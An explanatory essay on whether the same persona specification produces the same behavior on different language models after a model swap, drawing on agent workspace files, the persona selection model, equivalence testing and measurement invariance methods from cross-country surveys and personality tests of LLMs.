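# Does the same persona specification produce the same behavior on different language models?

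## What is held fixed, what is changed, and what counts as the same behavior

A persona specification is text that defines a character for a language model, including its name, manner, rules, and often memories from earlier conversations. Companies write specifications for customer-service agents, and private users write them for personal assistants. Because a specification is text, it can be given to any language model, but experiments are needed to show whether every model will then behave like the same character.

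OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, is one example. *Agent workspace*, a page of its documentation, describes a folder of plain files that the program gives to the model when a session starts. SOUL.md holds the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md the agent's name, AGENTS.md its operating instructions, USER.md the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md facts and decisions to remember. The owner chooses the model separately, in the program's configuration, and can switch to a different model that reads the same folder by changing one setting.

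Owners switch models for several reasons. A newer model may be more capable, or an older one may be retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and requests to it now fail. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic names Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, promises at least 60 days' notice of any retirement, and advises developers to test their applications on the newer model well before the retirement date. Owners may also switch to save money. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that switch models between sessions of one long task to balance performance against price. Some switches are automatic. When a provider keeps returning errors, the procedure in OpenClaw's *Model failover* moves the agent to the next model on the owner's list for that one turn and then switches back, so a single conversation may contain a reply from a second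 model.

The underlying model is the model that reads the persona specification and produces the behavior. A model swap replaces the underlying model and leaves the persona specification unchanged. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a triple (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ is the persona text with its memories and standing rules, and P is the task and the format it arrives in. A swap changes (M, Σ, P) to (M′, Σ, P).

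Holding Σ and P fixed takes some care. Many developers set a "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, but Anthropic's recent models reject any value except the default. An owner who set a different value for Sonnet 4.5 has to remove it when switching to Sonnet 5.5. The persona text can also fail to reach the model. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which the software sent the persona only with the command that opened a session. The conversation history survived, but on later commands the agent answered as Claude instead of as its persona. The model had not changed, but an owner who had swapped models that week would probably have blamed the new one. Memory also changes after a swap, because the new model writes the next entries.

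### Why the underlying model might matter

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to these models, give the standard formula, which in words is:

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

Here f is the network and θ its parameters or "weights", the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The persona specification is part of the "text so far". Some of it usually sits in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's first message. Stored memory is text from earlier sessions that the program puts back into the input. A model swap keeps all of this text and changes f and θ. The formula does not guarantee that two networks will behave similarly given the same text. One network can also give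 different replies to the same text, because the program usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Replication variation is the resulting spread between repeated runs of one model with one specification.

Developers set θ in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, articles and websites. In post-training, developers adjust it with example dialogues and feedback on its answers so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Researchers use "base model" only for a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained, but people who build agents often use the term for whatever finished model runs the agent. Even without a persona specification, a finished model has a default character, which is a recognizable manner with habits of politeness, caution and humor.

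*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of where a model's default character comes from. To predict what a novelist's villain or a forum user will write next, a model has to represent that speaker's aims and temperament, so it learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of them, the "Assistant" who answers the user. The paper formally treats post-training as updating on evidence. Pretraining gives a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training dialogue raises the probability of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the others. The result is still a distribution, which is narrowed further by the text the model reads at run time.

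On this account, a persona specification is evidence that arrives after post-training has already favored one character. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specification asks for a blunt adviser and multiplies the odds of a blunt Assistant by 9 on any model. If post-training left those odds at 1 to 2, they become 9 to 2, or about 82%. On a model trained strongly toward courtesy, with starting odds of 1 to 30, they become 9 to 30, or about 23%. The same specification, with the same force, therefore makes a blunt adviser likely on the first model and unlikely on the second. In practice, the specification's force probably varies between models too. A persona-by-model interaction occurs when a specification has a different effect on one underlying model than on another.

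As evidence for the account, Marks and colleagues cite work showing that traits such as sycophancy correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, and that system prompts and training data both shift the model along these directions. This fits the idea that persona text and post-training affect behavior through the same internal mechanisms. In their own experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, and that broke off just before the result. The heads task was among those the model preferred in earlier tests, and the tails task, a plan to poison a city's water, was among its least preferred. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The tilt toward preferred tasks held across 50 versions of the message, while the pretrained network behind Sonnet 4.5 gave the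 two outcomes roughly even odds.

So trained preferences influenced even the user's words. They might also influence a persona's words, though a half-finished user message is quite different from a persona specification. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text as a fragment of a computer file, much as a purely pretrained network would, with no sign of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behavior their account covers.

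### Identity in the files, identity in the weights

Many agent builders expect an agent's character to carry over from one model to another. In its SOUL.md template, OpenClaw tells the agent that its files are its memory and "how you persist". *Which File Does What?*, Nous Research's guide to another agent program, advises owners, as a rule of thumb, to put anything that should follow them everywhere into SOUL.md.

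Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, give the most careful version of this view. They define the persisting agent as its identity record, memory, code and prompts, and treat the model as a replaceable part, like the server. They moved a working agent from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to Claude, and its identity, memories and task records survived the move. They sensibly leave behavior out of the definition, because a copied agent may behave exactly like the original, so behavior cannot settle which of the two has the authority to act. They grant that another model may bring different wording, competence or style, and they state that their results do not establish behavioral equivalence. Their argument therefore doesn't tell an owner whether the agent will refuse the same requests after its model is replaced.

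The rival expectation is that much of a model's character is in its weights. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on how developers shape a model's personality, describes prompting as surprisingly effective but "not stable". Character training, a form of post-training, puts traits into the weights, which gives the model a steady persona in every conversation. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that training on personality-specific data has proved more robust than prompting. If the steady part of the character is in the weights, changing the model replaces it, though comparing training with prompting doesn't show how much a prompted character would change.

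The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since a file can clearly carry a name, a list of past decisions and an explicit rule. They dispute whether it can carry dispositions, such as how firmly the agent holds to the rule under pressure. ClawSouls, a vendor with more than 80 ready-made personas, acknowledged in an undated post that every persona standard implies an owner can define an agent once and run it anywhere, and that "Nobody has tested this." The company expected trouble when a persona that calls for directness and no pleasantries runs on a model trained to be polite to everyone. It planned to put 20 questions to one persona on four models, with an evaluator who would not know which model had answered, and left the results for a later version. Other researchers have since run tests of this kind.

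### Four things "the same" could mean

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to decide on refund requests. It writes a strict, a neutral and a lenient persona for the agent and runs each persona on two models, once with calm customers and once with customers who push back. The invented figures below are the percentage of improper requests that the agent refuses.

| Persona | Model A, calm | Model A, pushed | Model B, calm | Model B, pushed |
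|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 75 | 65 | 35 |
| Neutral | 50 | 45 | 50 | 25 |
| Lenient | 20 | 15 | 35 | 15 |

"Equivalent" might mean the same average level. With calm customers, the neutral persona meets this standard, at 50% on both models, but the strict persona differs by 15 points. This meaning matters to a company that budgets for refunds. It is also the most demanding meaning for a questionnaire, because a score has to mean the same thing on both models before averages can be compared. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and divide it into levels.

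A second meaning of "same behavior" is that the personas rank in the same order on both models. In every column, both models refuse most often with the strict persona and least often with the lenient one, with neutral in between. That may be enough for somebody choosing the firmest persona on the list. But the ranking doesn't show how much the persona changes each model's behavior. With calm customers, switching from lenient to strict raises the refusal rate by 60 points on Model A and by 30 on Model B.

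Equivalence can also mean reacting the same way when the situation changes, which is probably what people mean when they ask whether an agent has kept its values. When customers push, the strict persona's score falls by 5 points on Model A and 30 on Model B. Someone who tested only the neutral persona with calm customers would have seen no difference between the two agents.

The fourth compares the difference between models with ordinary noise. If the strict persona on Model A refuses 80% of requests in one batch and 78% in the next, a 2-point gap between models is unremarkable, but a 15-point gap is notable. Kang and colleagues define drift this way, counting a difference between two models only when it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same model. A difference should meet this minimum to count, but the test is not sufficient on its own. An erratic agent passes easily because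 its own runs differ so much. Averages over larger batches also fluctuate less, so with enough data almost any two models will fail, even if the gap is too small to matter.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

Many comparisons of models find no statistically significant difference, and readers tend to conclude that the models are alike. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. Unsurprising data may mean that the models are alike, or that the researcher collected too little data to tell. A test with ten questions will rarely find a significant difference, even between models that do differ.

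Kang and colleagues conclude that one model swap preserved the agent's behavior, but their data cannot rule out a difference as large as one they count as drift between another pair of models. The two models in the swap differed by 0.7 percentage points in how often the agent followed policy, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from −1.8 to +3.5. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 3.3 points, the gap they count as drift in the other pair.

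Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test takes a difference as the default and requires evidence of sameness. Before looking at any data, the tester fixes an equivalence margin, δ, which is the largest difference that will still count as "the same". The tester then computes the 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ. The figure is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, each of which cuts 5% from one end. One tests against the possibility that the true difference is −δ or lower, and the other against the possibility that it is +δ or higher.

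For the pair above, rescaling the published 90% interval would give a range from about −1.4 to +3.0. The two models are equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but the result is undecided with a margin of 2, because the interval extends beyond 2 and also contains zero. An interval from 0.3 to 1.1 would show a real difference, but a negligible one with a margin of 2. Small samples produce wide intervals and make equivalence harder to claim, so researchers who want to claim it have no incentive to run a small test.

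The tester has to set the margin by judging how much harm a difference would do, because no formula supplies it. A two-point increase in wrong drug doses is more serious than the same increase in improper refunds. The same test also works for reactions to pressure if the tester applies the margin to the difference between the two models' drops.

### Self-report, observer rating and behavioral measure

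A disposition such as agreeableness or firmness is a latent trait, which means testers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from several answers or acts. They can use three kinds of evidence.

Self-report is what the model says about itself, for instance when a tester asks the refund agent whether it keeps to policy under pressure. Self-reports are easy to collect, but a persona specification often contains the answer. The persona in the study by Kang and colleagues includes the line that rules are non-negotiable, and a model can repeat that line without acting on it.

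An observer rating is a judge's assessment of the output. The judge may be a person, but is now often another language model that reads the transcript and gives, for example, a firmness score from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues note that language model judges have known biases, including a tendency to favor longer answers and text like their own. These biases are a particular problem when comparing models, because a new model that differs only in writing longer answers could appear to have a different character.

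A behavioral measure records what the model does in a task, such as which option it picks, whether it issues a refund, or how many words it types into a search box. A fixed rule can often score these actions, so no judge is needed. But each measure captures only a narrow part of the model's behavior. Kang and colleagues note that the multiple-choice decisions in their own benchmark may miss differences in how an agent goes about its work, and one refused refund is weak evidence of how firm a model is in general.

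## How surveys across countries are tested for comparable measurement

Researchers who compare survey answers across countries face a problem much like the one created by swapping language models. Suppose people in two countries answer a question about firmness, and the averages are 3.3 and 3.8. People in the second country may be firmer. But equally firm people there may also circle a higher number because the translator chose a milder word or because local manners favor agreeing. Researchers can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

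Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance requires scores to be comparable, not equal. Two countries can have very different averages on an invariant questionnaire. If a questionnaire lacks invariance, identical averages can hide a real difference.

### The definition and the factor model

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. A set of scores is measurement invariant if, for all values of x, w and v,

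F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the scores, w for the latent trait, v for the variable that groups people, such as country, and F for the probability distribution of the scores. The formula means that once you know how firm somebody is, also knowing their country doesn't help you predict their answers. Countries may still differ in how firm their people are.

The condition covers the spread of the scores as well as their average. Meredith explains why with the example of choosing employees or students by test score. If scores are noisier in one group than in another, equally qualified applicants have different chances of being chosen. The condition also holds only for the grouping the researcher tested. A test that is invariant between men and women may no longer be invariant once the researcher divides each sex by age.

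Testers usually connect the latent trait to the answers with the factor model, which for one person's answer to one item is:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero, and the loading is how many points the score rises when the trait rises by one. The error is everything else that affects the score, including misreadings, mood and anything specific to that item. The trait has no natural scale, so the researcher has to choose one, for instance by setting the trait's average in one country to 0 and its variance to 1.

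Researchers estimate the loadings from how answers to different items correlate, so they need more than one item per trait. If people who agree with one firmness item tend to agree with the others, a common trait plausibly explains the pattern, and the items that correlate most strongly with the rest get the highest loadings. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which trait, then checks how well the model reproduces the averages, variances and covariances in the data.

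### Four levels of invariance

To compare countries, researchers fit the factor model to all of them at once and then add requirements in steps. The first, configural invariance, requires the same items to measure the same trait in every country but lets the loadings and intercepts differ. If the firmness items split into two unrelated clusters in one country, that country fails the requirement and has no single firmness score to compare. Configural invariance alone doesn't justify comparing scores across countries.

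Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across countries. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in country A and 0.4 in country B, and a training course raises everyone's firmness by two units. Scores rise by 1.6 points in A and 0.8 in B, so the course looks twice as effective in A although it changed people equally. With equal loadings, a one-unit change in the trait changes the score by the same number of points in both countries. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how much firmness increases with age, but they still can't compare averages.

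For averages they need scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts. Suppose that the loading is 0.8 and the trait is 1 in both countries, but the intercept is 2.5 in A and 3.0 in B:

- Country A: 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.3
- Country B: 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8

The two countries' scores differ by half a point even though their firmness is the same. These intercepts can also hide a difference in firmness. If firmness in B were only 0.375, the expected score there would be 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 3.3, and the two countries would have the same score.

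Strict invariance also requires the errors to have the same variance in every country. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this level, because comparisons of averages and relationships don't depend on it. Meredith argues that fair selection does depend on it, because applicants from some groups would otherwise have noisier scores.

### Deciding whether a level holds

Adding a requirement can never improve the model's fit to the data, so the researcher has to decide how much worse the fit can get before rejecting the requirement. The older method is a chi-square test of whether the fit worsens by more than chance would produce. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, simulations showed that this test is often too strict and depends heavily on sample size.

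Most researchers now use fit indices. The comparative fit index, or CFI, compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which the items have nothing to do with one another:

CFI = 1 − (misfit of the factor model ÷ misfit of the baseline)

A CFI of .98 means that the factor model has 98% less misfit than the baseline. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and zero indicates perfect fit. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of ways the data could have failed to fit the model. Adding constraints adds degrees of freedom, so RMSEA can fall even when total misfit grows.

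Researchers often require a CFI of at least .90, or a stricter .95, and an RMSEA of at most .08. To accept the next level of invariance, they usually require that the CFI fall by no more than .01. This limit resembles an equivalence margin, but it is expressed in model fit, so researchers can't tell from it how many points of a country's average are due to the questionnaire.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

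*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) shows how these rules work in practice. The researchers asked 9,000 people in six European countries, including Germany, and in China, Taiwan and the United States to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. In three of the uses, AI does not apply lethal force. It finds supply routes in satellite images, recommends evacuation routes, or steers drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, it identifies targets for air strikes, suggests attacks during combat, or runs a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

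They tested a model with one factor, general support for military AI, and a model with separate factors for non-lethal and lethal uses.

| Level | CFI, one factor | RMSEA, one factor | CFI, two factors | RMSEA, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .982 | .083 | .987 | .073 |
| Metric | .980 | .071 | .986 | .064 |
| Scalar | .965 | .081 | .977 | .072 |
| Strict | .940 | .094 | .958 | .083 |

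In the one-factor model, the CFI falls by .002 at the metric step, so the loadings pass, but it falls by .015 at the scalar step, so the intercepts fail. In the two-factor model, the CFI falls by .009 at the scalar step, just within the limit. This is weak support for comparing averages, particularly since respondents hardly distinguished the two factors, which correlate at .96.

Jungherr and colleagues appropriately base their main findings on relationships, for which metric invariance is enough, and treat the country averages as approximate. For example, people who rate the benefits of AI one point higher support its military use by 0.45 points more. On the six-item index, respondents in China averaged 5.39 and those in Germany 4.83, but an unknown part of that gap may come from differences in the intercepts.

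Whether a model passes also depends on which fit index is used. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (2025), which tests a dental questionnaire for young children, uses a common companion rule that allows the RMSEA to rise by up to .015. The RMSEA of the one-factor military model rose by .011 at the scalar step and .012 at the strict step. The model would have passed every level under that rule alone.

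### Finding the items that fail

A failed scalar test shows that some intercepts differ, but not which ones. An item has differential item functioning if people with the same level of the trait tend to answer it differently depending on their group. To tell whether an item favors one country, researchers need to know how far the countries differ in the trait, but their only evidence of that difference comes from the items themselves. They therefore assume that a few items, called anchor items, work the same way in both groups, use them to estimate the difference in the trait, and check the remaining items against that estimate.

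The military survey's published averages allow a rough version of this check for Germany and Taiwan, using every item except the autonomous defense system as an anchor. Respondents in Taiwan averaged 5.35 on those five items and those in Germany 5.01, a gap of 0.34. On the autonomous system the averages were 5.06 and 4.15, a gap of 0.91. General support should explain about a third of a point of that gap, or slightly less because this item has the lowest standardized loading of the six, which leaves more than half a point unexplained. This informal check suggests that Germans had an objection to the autonomous system beyond their general view of military AI.

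A likely reason is principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions, which Jungherr and colleagues measured separately in the same survey. This opposition was almost unrelated to support on the full index, but people with more of it rated the autonomous system clearly lower. German respondents scored higher on it than Taiwanese respondents, 5.79 against 5.37, if those scores are themselves comparable. This fits Meredith's proposed explanation of item bias, that an item also picks up a trait the testers did not mean to measure and on which the groups differ.

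The method's weak point is the choice of anchors. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used more than 100 language models as respondents and languages as groups. The models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions in up to 11 languages. As anchors, the researchers used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question's difficulty differed from its difficulty in English by more than the anchors implied. They traced the instability in difficulty to particular questions, not to whole languages. But if translation into one language had made nearly all the questions harder by the same amount, the anchors would have become harder too, and the change would have appeared as lower ability in that language.

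### Comparing groups when full invariance fails

A researcher who has found the faulty items can let those items' loadings and intercepts differ between countries and hold only the others equal, which is called partial invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues trace it to proposals that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages. Some later studies found two items insufficient, but in simulations published in 2019, partial invariance worked under a range of conditions. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found it in about a third of the tests they reviewed.

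Approximate methods do not require exact equality. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes that differences between countries are scattered around zero with a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, about 95% of the differences would be within 0.2 of zero. This assumption suits data from many countries with many small differences that cancel out. It is harmful when there are a few large differences, because it pulls the deviant items toward the average and distorts the other items.

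The alignment method starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. That model leaves the countries' average traits undetermined, because a higher score can come from either a higher trait or a higher intercept. Alignment chooses the trait averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible across countries. For Germany and Taiwan, it would probably attribute about a third of a point to general support and the rest to the item on the autonomous system. The method relies on most items being comparable.

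None of these methods can detect a shift that affects all the items together. If every item has a loading of 0.8, raising all the intercepts by 0.4 has the same effect on the average scores as raising the trait by 0.5. A response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, can therefore be mistaken for a trait unless the questionnaire includes reverse-worded items, on which agreeing counts against the trait. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, also cautions that passing an invariance test does not guarantee equivalent measurement.

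### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) applied alignment to a well-known study in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions judged how trustworthy scientists are. The questionnaire has 12 items on four factors, including competence, benevolence and openness. The CFI was .956 at the configural level, .950 at the metric level and .921 at the scalar level. The drop of .029 from the metric to the scalar level is nearly three times the usual limit. A partial invariance model produced no stable estimates, and alignment gave usable results only for benevolence and openness.

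When Yang and Ma ranked the countries by the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 changed position, by a median of three places and at most 15. The order stayed broadly the same, with a rank correlation of .971 between the old and new lists. People in a country near the top of the list therefore very probably trust scientists more than people in one near the bottom, but the difference between 20th and 23rd place means little. Yang and Ma advise caution with such rankings and with associations drawn from the same scores. They also question whether a framework developed with online samples in the United States means the same thing in 68 countries, and suggest gathering qualitative evidence on how people in different places understand trustworthiness.

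Most of the reshuffling came from dropping six of the 12 items, and only a small part came from aligning the scores to correct for non-invariance. Ranking the countries by the ordinary, unaligned score on the six items from the two remaining factors changed 62 positions from the original list. Aligning those six items then moved 36 countries, by a median of one place, and the two six-item rankings correlated at .995. Dropping items also mattered more than alignment for a regression finding. The original study had linked lower trust to populist attitudes toward science, and the link disappeared with the aligned scores. The regression results from the aligned and unaligned six-item scores both differed significantly from those of the original 12-item score, but not from each other.

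The reanalysis also shows that a good overall fit can hide poor fit in individual countries. The configural model passed for all 68 countries together, but when Yang and Ma fitted it to each country separately, using survey weights, only 37 met even their looser standard. The CFI was .984 in the United States and .591 in Albania. Without the weights, 56 countries passed, so the weighting explains many of the failures but not all.

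### Are the standards too strict?

Critics object that the cutoffs are conventions and that real surveys hardly ever meet them. Defenders concede both points. Leitgöb and colleagues acknowledge that survey data rarely support full invariance, and the dental study notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cutoffs. Putnick and Bornstein found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI tend to achieve higher levels of invariance, as one would expect if the choice of test affects the result. Cutoffs that nearly every survey fails also do little to distinguish slightly flawed comparisons from worthless ones.

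Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, reject the routine use of invariance tests. They argue that invariance standards grew out of concern for fairness when institutions select individuals, and that comparing cultures is a different task. They would accept a measure that is not invariant if it has group-level external validity, meaning that country scores correlate with outside facts as theory predicts. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, agree that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but question whether such correlations can replace it. That doubt is reasonable, because if people in richer countries were more willing to choose high numbers, their scores would correlate with national wealth whatever the questionnaire was meant to measure.

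Other critics question the factor model itself, which assumes that the trait causes the answers. A researcher can instead define a trait as the sum of its parts, as a cost-of-living index is a sum of prices. The parts then have no common cause and need not rise and fall together. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that critics who view human values this way have not given enough theoretical justification and have ignored how much harder this view makes it to validate a questionnaire.

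The objection to the cutoffs is sound, but unequal intercepts still distort comparisons between countries. An intercept that is half a point higher adds half a point to a country's score on that item, whatever CFI cutoff is used. Estimating the distortion in points and comparing it with the difference under study would be more useful than a pass-or-fail test. A distortion of 0.05 would hardly affect a gap of 0.6, but it could account for all of a gap of 0.04.

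### From countries to underlying models

To use the method on personas, the tester treats the underlying models as the countries, many different persona specifications as the respondents, and questions or task scenarios as the items. Every persona answers every item on every model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply Meredith's definition and the item equation to language models in *Position*, a paper against using human tests on AI systems. They focus mostly on comparing models to people, but they also raise the question of invariance between models. In their view, if a test doesn't work equally well in two groups, either the test is flawed or the trait is a different thing in each.

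The parts of the equation carry over. An intercept is a model's tendency toward some answer whatever the persona. A model that its developers trained heavily in courtesy might have a high intercept on "I thank every customer", even with a persona that isn't especially agreeable. A loading shows how far an answer changes as the persona's trait changes. For two underlying models, A and B, the levels then have these meanings:

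| Level | What holds on both models | What the tester may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items form one trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric | A change in the trait changes the answers equally | How much the trait changes between a lenient and a strict persona, or between calm and pushy customers |
| Scalar | Personas with the same trait get the same expected answers | Whether the strict persona is as strict on B as on A |
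| Strict | Answers scatter equally around what the model predicts | Whether one answer is equally good evidence on A and on B |

Metric invariance is enough to compare how models react to pressure, because the intercept cancels when the tester subtracts a model's score under pressure from its score without pressure. This works only if the pressure doesn't change the intercept, for instance by making a model apologize in every answer.

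Persona testers have an advantage over survey researchers. A survey comparing Germany and Taiwan has to question different people in each country, but a tester can run the same persona specification on both models. The design is closest to a panel study, in which the same people answer twice, and the analysis has to account for the pairing. The same specification may still produce a different trait on each model, so not every gap in the scores is necessarily caused by the questionnaire. Because testers are trying to find out whether the trait stays the same, they can't use personas presumed to be unchanged as anchors. The anchors have to be items that there is reason to trust on both models.

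### Why repeated runs are not new respondents

Running one persona 500 times produces 500 rows of data, but they all come from a single respondent. A factor model estimates its loadings from differences in the trait, and within one persona on one model the trait stays nearly constant. The rows differ mainly because of replication variation, the error between runs, so a factor analysis of them would describe the structure of that error. If some answers rise and fall together, the cause may be an accident of the run, such as a curt opening sentence that makes all the later answers curt.

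Ten personas with 100 runs each count as ten respondents with precisely measured scores, not as 1,000 respondents. Averaging the runs reduces the error in each persona's score, but extra runs can't replace variety among the personas, and neither can 500 copies of a template that differ only in name and job title. The personas have to differ in the trait being measured, from very lenient to very strict, and preferably in other ways too, so that strictness doesn't always coincide with, say, a formal tone.

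ClawSouls announced a plan to ask one persona 20 questions on four models, which would give four groups of one respondent each. This could show that the answers differ, but not whether the questions measure the same thing on each model. Even the smallest national sample in the trust survey, from Uruguay, had 312 people.

### Why the instrument has to pass first

The tester should first check that the factor model fits the data from each language model separately, since a pooled result can hide a poor fit in one group, as it did with Albania. If the items don't form a single trait on one of the language models, requiring equal loadings can only make the fit worse. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) stops at this step because none of the language models' data fitted any model of human personality acceptably.

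*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls factor analysis of persona data "both trivial and irrelevant" as a sign of model capability, because even human populations often fail the tests. That is a fair objection to using invariance to judge how realistic a simulated personality is. But for a tester who wants to compare scores across a model swap, frequent failures among humans are a reason to check whether the scores are comparable. The argument that invariance matters only when selecting individuals doesn't remove the need for this check, since an owner choosing between two models for one agent is in much the same position as an employer choosing between two applicants.

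The order matters because no later step can correct a faulty instrument. Suppose the strict persona scores 3.3 for firmness on model A and 3.8 on model B, and the whole gap comes from the intercepts. More runs will only estimate the half-point gap more precisely. The scores will fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, although the persona is equally firm on both models. If instead a higher intercept makes up for a weaker trait, the scores will pass the same test even though the persona is less firm on one model.

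A passing result applies only to the models, personas and items tested. A new version of a model counts as a new group, so the earlier result doesn't extend to it.

An agent's owner doesn't need measurement invariance when the measured behavior is itself what matters. If a refund agent approves 20% of improper requests on one model and 65% on another, the company can tell that it loses more money with the second without a theory of latent traits. Invariance becomes necessary when someone treats the refund decisions as evidence of general firmness and expects the agent to be just as firm about passwords.

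## One personality test given to people and to models playing personas

Most researchers who have tested language models for measurement invariance have compared them with people, not with one another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, which Tom Sühr and three colleagues first posted in 2023, was among the earliest direct tests. It covers the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat. All three are several generations old, so the numbers don't describe current models, but the method is still useful.

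The team used questionnaires for the Big Five, the traits into which psychologists most often divide personality (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They gave the models a 50-item questionnaire without any persona and compared the answers with 1,015,342 sets of answers from people who took it online. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, to a degree unusual in people. Each model counts as a single respondent here.

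The team needed many respondents to study the traits, so they gave the models personas. Each persona was a few short statements about a fictional person, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practices yoga daily. Each model played 100 of these people and, for each one, answered the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire with 12 items per trait. In one version, the model answered each item in a fresh conversation. In the other, it answered all 60 items in one conversation and could see its earlier answers. Without personas, the GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1, which ruled out a factor analysis.

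In human data, answers to the 12 extraversion items vary together and largely independently of answers to the other 48 items, and the same is true of the items for each other trait. None of the three models produced this pattern in either version. The table gives the confirmatory factor analysis results for the version with fresh conversations. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly the items of one scale vary together. The team accepted an alpha of .70 or more and required a CFI of .95. Facets are narrower parts of a trait, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy within extraversion.

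| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .85 | .47 | .46 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .39 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .50 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

The factor models fit badly for every language model, although the alphas were high enough that a tester who checked only those would have trusted the questionnaire. Giving a model its earlier answers raised most of the CFI values, but none exceeded .78.

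The result is less clear-cut because people also miss the .95 standard, and with one factor per trait GPT-4 does almost as well as they do. The large gap is in the three-facet model, at .90 for people and .50 for GPT-4. When the team added a factor for the general tendency to agree, which brings human answers to an acceptable fit or close to it, the calculation found no solution for any of the language models. The human figure for all five traits comes from the 50-item questionnaire instead of the BFI-2, so that column is only a loose comparison. The sample of 100 respondents is also small for 60 items. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) cites a guideline of ten respondents per item, or about 300 in all.

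Even so, the evidence is enough to reject invariance between people and these three models, because the test items don't group into the same traits in both. The team suggested that future work compare groups of models, such as Llama and GPT.

### Why another team reported valid scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They tested 18 models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, with two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 scales for related matters such as aggression and creativity. They made 1,250 versions of each item by combining 50 short self-descriptions with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer options.

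They then checked whether the scores were related in the ways personality scores should be. Two extraversion scales should correlate strongly with each other, and more strongly than either does with a scale for another trait. Higher agreeableness should go with lower aggression. Models post-trained to follow instructions mostly showed these patterns, particularly the larger ones. Scores on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at .90 on average in GPT-4o and in Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model. The average correlation was .05 in PaLM 62B, which had no such training, and .87 in the trained version of the same size.

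The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the conclusion to some models "under specific prompting configurations". The opening of Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* omits that qualifier and says the personality of chatbots can be "reliably tested and precisely shaped".

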